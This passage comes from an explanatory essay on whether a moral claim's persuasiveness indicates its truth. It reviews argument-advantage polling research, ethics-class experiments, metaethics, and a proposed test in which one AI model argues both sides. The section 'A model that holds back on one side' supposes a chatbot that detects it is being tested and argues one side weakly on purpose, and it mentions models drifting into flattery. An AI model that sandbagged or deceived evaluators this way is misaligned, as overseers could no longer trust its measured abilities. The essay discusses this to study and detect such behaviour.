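If someone ticks fairness and harm for "yes" but only liberty for "no", the score is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. An issue's score is the average across everyone who judged it. It can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means "no" has the advantage. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about these scores. People who disagree about abortion, for example, can still agree about which arguments each side uses. Across 27 issues, scores based on liberals' answers had a correlation of 0.92 with scores based on conservatives' answers.

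The theory explains how such an advantage could move a whole population. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are each split evenly on an issue, and everyone hears one argument against their own view. Conservatives have a 10% chance of switching in either direction. Liberals have a 10% chance of switching to the advantaged side but only a 4% chance of leaving it, because they ignore many of the arguments against it. Five liberals join the advantaged side and two leave, so 53 liberals now hold that view. Five conservatives move each way, so they remain evenly split. In the next round, conservatives meet more people who hold the advantaged view, so they hear its arguments more often and begin to move towards it too.

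### How well argument advantage predicts opinion

Strimling and colleagues tested the theory on 44 years of American polling in a 2019 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed across 74 moral issues, according to *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025). Support from loyalty, authority and purity arguments explained little of it.

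American opinion on same-sex marriage shows the pattern. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) cites polls in which 62% of Americans said in 2000 that the law should not recognise such marriages, and 60% said in 2015 that it should. Supporters appealed to fairness, while opponents relied mostly on authority and purity. Over the same period, the share who found abortion morally acceptable stayed at around 45%. Both sides of the abortion debate appeal to harm and fairness, with one citing the deaths of women in clandestine clinics and the other the killing of a child.

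The 2019 study measured the arguments after most of the change in opinion had happened, so people may have found respectable arguments for a view only after it became popular for some other reason. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) avoided this problem by publishing their predictions before the next wave of a large American survey came out. They then checked 60 of those predictions against the new data.

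They got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for a forecast that continued past trends. But they explained only 13% of the variation in the changes, and their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for predicting no change. When they left out 14 opinions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, they got the direction right for 76% and explained 39% of the variation, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. The pandemic had also forced the survey to change its methods, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The results therefore support the theory but show that it is a poor guide to any three-year period.

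The theory has also done fairly well outside the United States. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues compared argument advantage with changes in opinion on 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation was 0.63 using all the data, and 0.87 and 0.54 in the two sets of issues they had chosen in advance. The table shows some of the theory's successes and failures. The odds in the table are the share of people who hold a view divided by the share who don't.

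| View | Argument advantage | Odds after ten years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.90 times |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.43 times |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.27 times |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | 1.40 times |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 times |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.79 times |

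If 30% of people accept homosexuality and the odds of acceptance multiply by 1.9 over a decade, the share rises to about 45%. To explain the failure on immigrants' rights, the researchers suggest that rising migration changed people's concerns. They say less about the failure on beating children. Opinion on that question also moved against the advantaged side, though data were available from only 35 of the societies.

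Eriksson and colleagues looked for signs that conversation was causing the trend. Liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal moral views, especially on issues with a larger argument advantage. Among conservatives, moral views varied little with how often they discussed politics. The theory predicts this pattern, but people who enjoy political discussion may differ from others in many ways.

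### Why accepted arguments need not be true

Argument advantage could produce an uneven result in a persuasion symmetry test even if moral truth played no part. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues' *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* attributes the trend to liberals' refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of argument, which lets them pull public opinion in their direction. The 2025 study also found that opinion followed argument advantage faster in societies that relied more on harm and fairness. In an imaginary society where a large minority cared only about purity, the same mechanism could pull opinion the other way.

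A defender of the method can reply that nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness because they really matter morally. That may be right, but the surveys can't show it, because they record which arguments people accept, and people have accepted bad arguments before.

The measure also doesn't account for how strong an argument is, so a trivial harm and a terrible one each get one tick. And it can hide the point in dispute. For example, the argument that "someone suffers" supports giving up bacon only if a pig counts as someone, which is much of what the woman and the chatbot disagree about.

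A chatbot might also shrink the advantage. The theory assumes that people can credibly defend a position with only certain kinds of argument. But for an experiment with 375 people, Jansson and Strimling wrote both harm or fairness arguments and other kinds of argument for each of nine positions. They defended military spending with patriotism and with the protection of human rights and people who are badly off, and universal healthcare with unfairness and with purifying America of infectious diseases. As they had predicted, arguments about harm and fairness could sway people in general, while the others swayed conservatives. They argued for only one side of each issue, so the experiment didn't test arguments for the opposing positions. Still, since two researchers could find a fairness argument for military spending, a capable AI system can probably find one for nearly any position.

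In his 2019 essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Scott Alexander worries that reasoned debate can favour the wrong side. He takes an example from Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. People in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, washing and resting bitter manioc before they eat it, which removes the cyanide. A sceptic who only boiled the roots would notice no bitterness and feel fine, and the poisoning might take years to appear. In a debate, the sceptic could argue clearly that the extra work was wasted, while the cook could say only that her mother did it this way.

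A moral rule could be like that. The view that people must always love and respect their parents, whatever the parents' faults, has an argument advantage of −0.15 in the 2025 study, and it has been slowly losing support. If the rule does good that is hard to put into words, its defenders will have to appeal to tradition, which many listeners reject. Public debate would then lead people to reject the rule by mistake. However, people have also defended cruel customs by appealing to tradition, so this worry is no guide to which customs deserve protection.

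### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Shifts in public opinion take decades and have many causes. Over shorter periods, moral views can be hard to change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite evidence that the more people see an attitude as a moral matter, the less it changes in response to persuasive arguments. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed four small datasets on honesty and charitable giving and found no overall effect of ethics teaching on behaviour, though he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

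He later ran a much better test with Peter Singer and another colleague, and published it under almost the same title (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

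Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, which covered an early version of the study, reported no sign of the effect fading during the two months that the researchers monitored.

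The receipts make this unusually good evidence, because students who wanted to please their teachers could have given the expected answer on a questionnaire without changing what they bought for lunch. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports a follow-up with 730 students. All of them read and discussed James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't, so upsetting pictures don't seem to explain the change in opinion.

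Rachels combines two of the possible advantages. He argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which almost everyone accepts, and then describes what happens on farms, which readers can check. But the classes supply only one arm of a persuasion symmetry test, because nobody taught a third group the best case for eating meat. That case might have moved students just as far in the other direction, although students who already ate meat freely had less room to change their behaviour. Students may also have taken the choice of reading as a hint about what their teachers believed. That is hard to rule out, because recommendations influenced people without any argument in the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues.

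### What the theories of moral truth predict

Whether we should expect true moral claims to be more persuasive than false ones also depends on what makes a moral claim true. Philosophers disagree about this, and the same test result can mean different things under different theories.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists also think that people can recognise moral truths by reflecting on them, roughly as they can see that two quantities equal to a third must equal each other. These realists should expect some truth advantage, at least among careful listeners, because a persuader on the true side can point to a truth that listeners are able to recognise. They could attribute one even result to haste or bias, but repeated even results among careful, well-informed listeners would make it harder to maintain that people are good at recognising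 moral truth. Realists who think that people detect moral facts badly would have no reason to be surprised by such results.

Sharon Street challenged the first kind of realist in a 2006 paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For instance, parents think they should look after their children, and parents who felt that way left more descendants. A realist has to say how this influence relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to match the facts. If the realist says that evolution favoured people who could detect moral facts, Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation, because caring for children helped people's genes survive whether or not there was any independent fact that they ought to do it.

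Listeners would find an appeal to their children's welfare persuasive whether or not the moral fact existed, so being persuaded by it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Realists can reply that reasoning lets people go beyond what evolution gave them, as it did when they developed calculus, which their ancestors didn't need to survive. Street answers that moral reasoning has to start from other values, which evolution also shaped. The realists' reply works only if people have some moral starting points that evolution doesn't explain.

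Street concludes that moral truth depends on what people value, and she defends a form of constructivism. Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true if it would survive some ideal process of reasoning, though they disagree about the process. Some say the true claims are those that informed and equal people would agree on, while Street says they are those that follow from a person's own values once they have thought those values through consistently.

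On this view, a true moral claim would by definition prevail under ideal conditions. A persuasion symmetry test can't confirm this, but it can show how far an actual conversation falls short of the ideal. If a chatbot can persuade people equally well that buying bacon is wrong and that it is acceptable, a constructivist may conclude that fifteen minutes with a one-sided speaker is a bad procedure. On Street's version, two people with different values could both be right, so a group's average result might hide that each argument had persuaded the people for whom its conclusion was true.

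Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not primarily describe facts. Many of them still call moral claims true. On their view, someone who says "it is true that buying bacon is wrong" does little more than repeat that buying bacon is wrong. Suppose a test finds that the case against bacon persuades more people. An expressivist who opposes factory farming can say that the truth had an advantage, and one who approves of it can say that falsehood did. They accept the same results but disagree about whether buying bacon is wrong, which the test has not settled. An expressivist who thinks attitudes are better when people are well informed and have considered everyone affected could still use the test to find out which attitudes people adopt under those conditions.

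Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts, so no moral claim is true. They would attribute any uneven result to something other than an advantage of true claims over false ones.

### Moral progress or moral drift

Michael Huemer, a realist, thinks history provides the evidence Street's argument seems to rule out. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he points out that moral opinion in many societies has moved in the same broadly liberal direction over several centuries. Countries have abolished slavery, given women the vote and stopped torturing criminals in public. He argues that natural selection can't explain this, because the change happened too fast and often went against instincts such as favouring one's own group. He also argues that if the changes were only cultural fashion, different societies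 should have drifted in different directions. He thinks the best explanation is that people have slowly been overcoming their biases and getting closer to the moral truth.

A debunker explains the same history without appealing to moral truth. Part of the explanation is that people judge the past by their current values, so the changes that led to those values will look like improvements, whatever their direction. The shared direction is harder to explain this way, but argument advantage offers a mechanism. If people everywhere accept appeals to harm and fairness, but only some accept appeals to authority and purity, opinion in separate societies will tend to move the same way. Growing prosperity could add to the effect if, as the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued, people who feel secure care more about individual rights.

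Huemer could accept that whole mechanism and say that appeals to harm and fairness spread because they identify what matters, while appeals to purity lose ground because they often express disgust or prejudice. The debunker can answer, with Street, that evolution made people care about harm and fairness because groups whose members did so cooperated better. Both can explain the exceptions in the global data without much trouble, such as growing tolerance for beating children, which Huemer can treat as a temporary lapse and the debunker can treat as drift.

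Huemer and the debunker would disagree more sharply about a society that began with very different values. Huemer should expect careful, unbiased people there to move towards liberal views eventually, whatever arguments they accepted at first. The debunker should expect them to follow the arguments they already accepted. The global surveys come closest to testing this, and they show opinion moving in the liberal direction more slowly where people rely less on harm and fairness. The debunker predicts this pattern, but Huemer can say that people in those societies have more bias to overcome.

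## How to run the test on moral claims, and how it can mislead

Huemer and the debunker can argue about what a test result means only if the test was sound. None of the moral experiments described so far was a complete persuasion symmetry test. Some had no control group, some gave one side more room to shift people's views, and Lyu and colleagues' two AI systems did not argue for exact opposites. The design below combines parts of the published studies, but none of them used all of it.

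### A design assembled from published studies

1. Write pairs of claims that contradict each other, such as "buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" and "buying factory-farmed meat is not wrong". Half of the participants should rate one wording and half the other, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see.
2. Use the same model for both sides, with instructions that differ only in the conclusion. A random draw decides which side each participant hears. A control group chats with the model about something unrelated.
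3. Recruit people who rate the claim near the midpoint, say between 35 and 65 out of 100, so that both sides have similar room. Ask them for a second rating just before the conversation, and measure changes from that one.
4. Check whether the model really argued for its side in each conversation, and score its factual claims for accuracy. Count the claims too, because a side that gets 40 of them may beat a side that gets 20 whichever is right.
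5. Measure how far each group moved towards the side it heard, and what share of each group ended up persuaded, since the likelihood ratio depends on that share.
6. Have a further group read both cases, half of them in each order, and choose between them.
7. Ask everyone again weeks or months later, without the chatbot, and include some related cases that the conversation didn't mention.
8. Publish the plan before collecting any data, including the largest gap between the sides that will still count as even.

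The head-to-head comparison in step 6 needs its own check because a tie can mean either that the two cases are equally good or that the audience can't tell a good case from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with AI judges. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, and had four models write arguments for both parties. 20 AI judges (various models at different settings) then decided the cases after reading one argument for each party.

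A judge can seem hard to sway even when its verdicts are unreliable. The identity of the advocates affected the verdicts of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning less than those of any other judge. But when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, 58% of its verdicts changed, about as many as if it had tossed coins. When it read an argument for one party only, it gave up its original verdict 82% of the time. A test with people should therefore include some deliberately poor arguments. If participants don't prefer the good case for eating meat to the poor one, their inability to choose between the cases for and against means little.

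### Why "no significant difference" is not symmetry

Suppose a test with 50 people per side finds that the case against factory farming moved people 5 points further than the case for it. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error of the gap is 20 × √(2/50), or 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 12.8. The gap is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two sides were equally persuasive. The data are also compatible with a gap of 12 points, about as large as the effect of GPT-4o's arguments in the first conspiracy experiments.

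In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that there is no gap and check whether the data contradict this. A small study will often fail to contradict it even when the gap is large. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, below which they would call the result even, and assume that the real gap is at least that big. They then run two tests. If the margin is 3 points, one tests whether the data rule out a lead of 3 points or more for the first side, and the other does the same for the second side. The result counts as even only if both leads are ruled out. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and 3.

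The number of people needed is:

people per side = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test succeeds if there is really no gap. With a standard deviation of 20 and a margin of 3, the formula gives 2 × 400 × 8.57 / 9, or about 760 people per side. The standard error is then about 1.03 points, and the results could look like this:

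| Observed gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.2 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Even, to within 3 points |
| 1.8 points | 0.1 to 3.5 | −0.2 to 3.8 | Undecided |
| 2.5 points | 0.8 to 4.2 | 0.5 to 4.5 | Uneven |

A margin of 1 point would take nine times as many people, about 6,850 per side. This is a serious problem for the delayed follow-up. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months. With a 3-point margin, almost any two persuaders would count as even by then, because neither would have 3 points of effect left.

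The figure of 760 also assumes that the average view of people who hear no argument would stay the same. Suppose instead that it would drift 2 points towards "wrong", and that each case by itself moves people 10 points in its intended direction. The group that hears the case against factory farming will move 12 points towards "wrong", and the other group will move 8 points towards "not wrong". The drift therefore creates a 4-point gap even though the two cases are equally persuasive.

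Recruiting people near the midpoint can cause this kind of drift. If the public averages 70, and a tenth of the variation in ratings is momentary noise, people who happened to answer 50 will average about 52 the next time. Measuring from a second rating, as in step 3, should remove most of this drift. The control group shows any that remains, but estimating it precisely enough to correct the gap takes many people. For the same margin and power, the smallest total sample is about 1,520 people per side and 3,050 in the control group.

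### What each result would justify

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both cases move people, and an equivalence test finds the shifts even | Being persuaded by this model is little or no evidence about this claim. The claim may still be true. |
| The gap is not significant, but the equivalence test fails as well | None yet. The study needs more people. |
| Neither case moves anyone | None about persuasion, because no persuasion took place. |
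| One side wins, but the model often refused to argue the other or argued it half-heartedly | The model favours one side, perhaps because of its training. |
| One side wins with equal attempt rates, accuracy and numbers of claims | Something about the claim, the model or the audience favours that side. Truth is one candidate. |
| Each case alone persuades equally well, but most people who read both prefer the same one | Hearing a single case is poor evidence. Comparing the two may be better evidence. |
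| One side leads at first, but an adequately large follow-up finds the sides even | The lead may have come from novelty or a passing impression. |
| The sides are even on average over many claims but uneven on particular ones | The average is no guide to any single claim. |

### A model that holds back on one side

A model given the same instructions for both sides of a moral claim may not argue equally hard for each. Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o failed to argue for its assigned conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations, and a model could fail as often when assigned an unpopular moral view. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check for this before recruiting participants. One model tries to persuade GPT-4o, which plays a listener who initially doubts the claim. Another model labels whether each of the persuader's messages attempts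 to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

The researchers ran this on 600 topics, 100 of them socially or politically controversial. All the models tried to persuade on every harmless topic. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused any of the controversial ones. On a sample of messages, the automated labels matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 84% of the time. But the published results cover only attempts to make the listener accept each statement, so a persuasion symmetry test would require repeating the exercise with each statement reversed.

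Testers would also have to check the whole conversation. Kowal and colleagues found that attempts to persuade became less common over ten turns, as the models drifted onto side issues or began flattering the listener. If this happens sooner when a model argues one side, that side gets fewer turns of persuasion.

Half-hearted arguments are harder to catch than refusals. When the researchers told models how intensely to persuade on a 100-degree scale, the evaluator could not tell which degree was intended and often gave the same few scores, such as 85. So a model could begin its defence of eating meat with three sentences on how much pigs suffer and still get credit for an attempt.

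The two sides may also differ in style. In Carro and colleagues' debates, models attacked their opponents more when arguing against their own beliefs. An audience that dislikes aggression would then prefer the side the model believes.

Asking experts to rate the effort on each side may not help much. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same party and say which was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, only slightly more than chance would give.

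A more promising check is to change the persuader. If a gap appears with one company's model but not with another company's model or with human debaters paid to argue either side, the model is the likely cause. Researchers can also supply the model with arguments. Suttle and Lillis had a model compete against itself, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, between 51% and 68% of the time, though only one result was statistically significant on its own. A persuasion symmetry test could give the model a summary of philosophers' best published arguments on each side. If the gap then shrinks, the model had probably overlooked some of the weaker side's arguments.

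A model that can tell it is being tested could also argue one side badly on purpose. Suppose a meat company wants people to trust its chatbot's defence of factory farming. It could train the chatbot to argue weakly for vegetarianism whenever a conversation looks like an experiment. The test would then show a large advantage for eating meat, and the company could present this as a sign that its chatbot has moral insight. A capable enough model might do the same without being trained to, if it had goals of its own and understood what the test was for.

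It is difficult to detect when a model is holding back, since a weak argument looks much the same whether the model is holding back or the position is weak. Researchers could disguise the test as ordinary use, for example by having someone ask for help preparing for a school debate. They could also train a copy of the model to win with the weaker side. If a little training closes the gap, the original model was either holding back or had too little training in arguing that side, so its poor performance was not evidence that the position is weak. If the gap remains, the training may still have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

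### People who start at 50

Starting all participants near the midpoint equalises the room for change, but it doesn't make them neutral. One person may rate the claim about meat at 50 because she has never thought about it, and another because he has thought about it for years and can't decide. Participants may also share values that make one kind of argument more effective, as the research on argument advantage suggests. Their friends and newspapers may favour one side, so a difference at the follow-up may reflect what they heard or read after the conversation.

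The test can also make one side look stronger than it is because its argument is less familiar. Suppose most participants have often heard that factory farms are cruel, but have never heard a careful defence of factory farming. Their starting opinions already take the familiar argument into account, so hearing it again changes those opinions little, while the defence may change them a lot.

Researchers can reduce the effect of novelty by showing everybody a short summary of both sides before the first rating. But they may not want to remove it completely, because someone with moral insight may well point out a good reason that nobody had mentioned before, and a test that used only familiar arguments would miss this. It would be better to record which arguments were new to each participant, then see whether those arguments still have an effect months later.

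### Averages that hide the answer

Testing one claim takes about 1,520 people even in the simplest form of the test, so researchers may be tempted to spread their participants over many claims and report the average gap. That average can be very misleading because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If "wrong" leads by 8 points on ten claims and "not wrong" leads by 8 points on ten others, the average gap is zero even though every claim had an 8-point gap.

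Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, avoids this, but chance then inflates the average. With 50 people per side and no real gaps, the average size would still be about 3.2 points. The researchers would have to subtract the average expected from chance alone, or use a statistical model that estimates how much the real gaps vary.

The legal experiment shows how much single questions can differ. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to parties at random, so no advocate had the easier side overall. But individual AI judges significantly favoured one party in 40% to 93% of the cases, depending on the judge. The woman with the chatbot needs to know about the claim it argued to her, and she can't learn that from even a reassuring average over 50 other moral questions.

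### Calibrating on the wrongness of slavery

If a researcher finds the arguments for and against factory farming equally persuasive, the test may be unable to detect an advantage for the true side. The researcher can check this by running the test on claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that slavery is wrong. If the case against slavery isn't more persuasive than the case for it, the test is unlikely to reveal anything about harder questions.

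*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) reports a similar comparison using AI models. One model tried to talk another out of its choice, both in scenarios where either action might be justified and in clear-cut ones. When Llama 3.1 70B did this to Claude 3 Haiku, the probability that Haiku would choose a particular action changed by an average of 0.49 in the ambiguous scenarios and only 0.06 in the clear-cut ones. Both models are now old, and the researchers had picked a strong persuader and an easily persuaded listener. The persuader always argued against the listener's first choice, which in the clear-cut cases was presumably the accepted one. The result therefore shows that Haiku was hard to argue out of a widely shared view, but not that it would have been easy to argue into one.

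The same difficulty arises with people, because hardly anyone is undecided about slavery and researchers can't recruit participants near the midpoint of the scale. Someone who rates its wrongness at 98 out of 100 can move up only 2 points but down 98. Researchers could instead invent a less familiar practice, such as a country where people may sell a binding promise to work for one employer for life. More participants would start out unsure, but there would also be less agreement about the right answer.

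Refusals are a bigger problem here than with disputed claims. When Kowal and colleagues asked models to argue in favour of human trafficking, GPT-4o tried in 67% of conversations and refused in 32%, while several other models almost always refused. Companies have good reasons to build models that refuse this, but the refusals would skew the test's result before any listener had judged an argument. Researchers would also have to correct anyone the model persuaded, as they did in the conspiracy experiments.

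The most serious objection is that calibration measures agreement, not truth. Researchers in ancient Athens could have chosen the permissibility of slavery as one of their agreed claims. Aristotle, who thought that true and just things tend to prevail, defended slavery. If arguments for it had beaten arguments against it, they would have concluded that their test was working.

Using claims that people agree on now doesn't answer the objection, since we may be wrong too. It also biases the sample. Some claims probably became widely accepted because they were easy to argue for, so a test limited to them will overstate how persuasive true moral claims usually are. A claim may still be in dispute because the arguments for the right answer are hard to convey.

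Calibration is therefore more useful when it fails than when it succeeds. If a chatbot can move people as far towards slavery as away from it, an even result for bacon is to be expected and doesn't show that the two positions are equally well supported. If the case against slavery is much more persuasive, the test can detect the combined effect of better arguments and shared values, but researchers still won't know how much each contributed or whether the shared values are correct.

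### AI models as the audience

A thorough test needs thousands of people for each claim, so AI models are an attractive substitute audience. They cost little, they need no debriefing after being shown a defence of slavery, and researchers can repeat the test on them with every argument reversed. But they are useful only if they respond roughly as people do.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how models react to pressure in both directions. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, and collected 972,000 responses. Before each question came a note claiming that experts or a majority of people favoured one of the answers. The note gave no reasons. The researchers counted how often pressure in the right direction made a model correct a wrong answer, and how often pressure in the wrong direction made it abandon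 a right one. For the moral questions, "right" meant matching the label in an existing benchmark. With the most strongly worded notes, the averages were:

| Questions | Right before any pressure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

The last column averages the nine models' individual ratios. Dividing the average rates in the table gives a smaller contrast, about 1.26 for factual questions and 0.99 for moral ones. The models followed good advice more readily than bad on factual questions but followed both equally on moral questions, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. Asking the models to reason for a sentence or two first raised the rates of following good and bad moral advice to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently cut both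 rates to about 17%, but neither instruction made them more selective.

The first column shows that the models' original answers to the moral questions matched the labels only as often as coin tosses would. If those answers had no connection with the labels, the "right" and "wrong" ones were in effect two random samples of the same judgments, and pressure would change both equally often. The ratio would then be close to 1 however good the models were at weighing moral advice, so the finding may not show that AI listeners can't tell right from wrong in moral advice.

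Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed, and the ratio was still near 1, at 0.94. But their counts imply that the models matched the labels on these questions only about 51% of the time. That is surprisingly low for a benchmark that includes commonsense morality, and it raises doubts about whether the models interpreted the questions correctly in this format. The notes also contained no arguments, so the study measured deference rather than how the models would respond to good and bad moral reasons.

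There is some evidence that the content of arguments matters to AI listeners. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 contentious questions about history, politics and religion, with and without short arguments for one answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the favoured answer, "yes", to 13% of the questions without arguments and to 60% after reading the arguments in a single paragraph. When the researcher replaced them with arguments from another question in the same subject area, the figure fell to 20%. The model was therefore responding to what the arguments said, not merely to their presence. The study included arguments for only one side of each question, so it can't show whether arguments for the other side would have been as persuasive.

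But the same study shows how fragile such results are. When the same arguments came as a dialogue in which gpt-oss-120b had supposedly already agreed with each of them, it answered "yes" to only 17% of the questions. Suttle and Lillis found something similar when they gave AI judges a one-sided argument against their original verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its verdict 11% of the time when the argument accompanied the facts of the case, and 55% of the time when it came as a reply to the model's own earlier verdict. A gap of a few points between two moral positions would mean little when a model's answers depend this much on presentation.

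The choice of model matters too. With the strongly worded notes, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its right answers to moral questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%. In the legal cases, the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. The AI judges generally found GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, while neither of the law graduates ranked it last. The graduates disagreed with each other so often that this is weak evidence that people and AI judge differently, but it doesn't support using one in place of the other.

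AI audiences can still help researchers prepare by finding refusals, unconvincing arguments, and instructions that produce longer cases for one side. Researchers could then test a sample of claims on both people and models, and use models alone for the rest only if the gaps matched in size and direction. They should also choose an audience model from a different company than the persuader. If one company has trained both models to disapprove of factory farming, the case against it may easily persuade the AI audience, whether or not it would persuade people.
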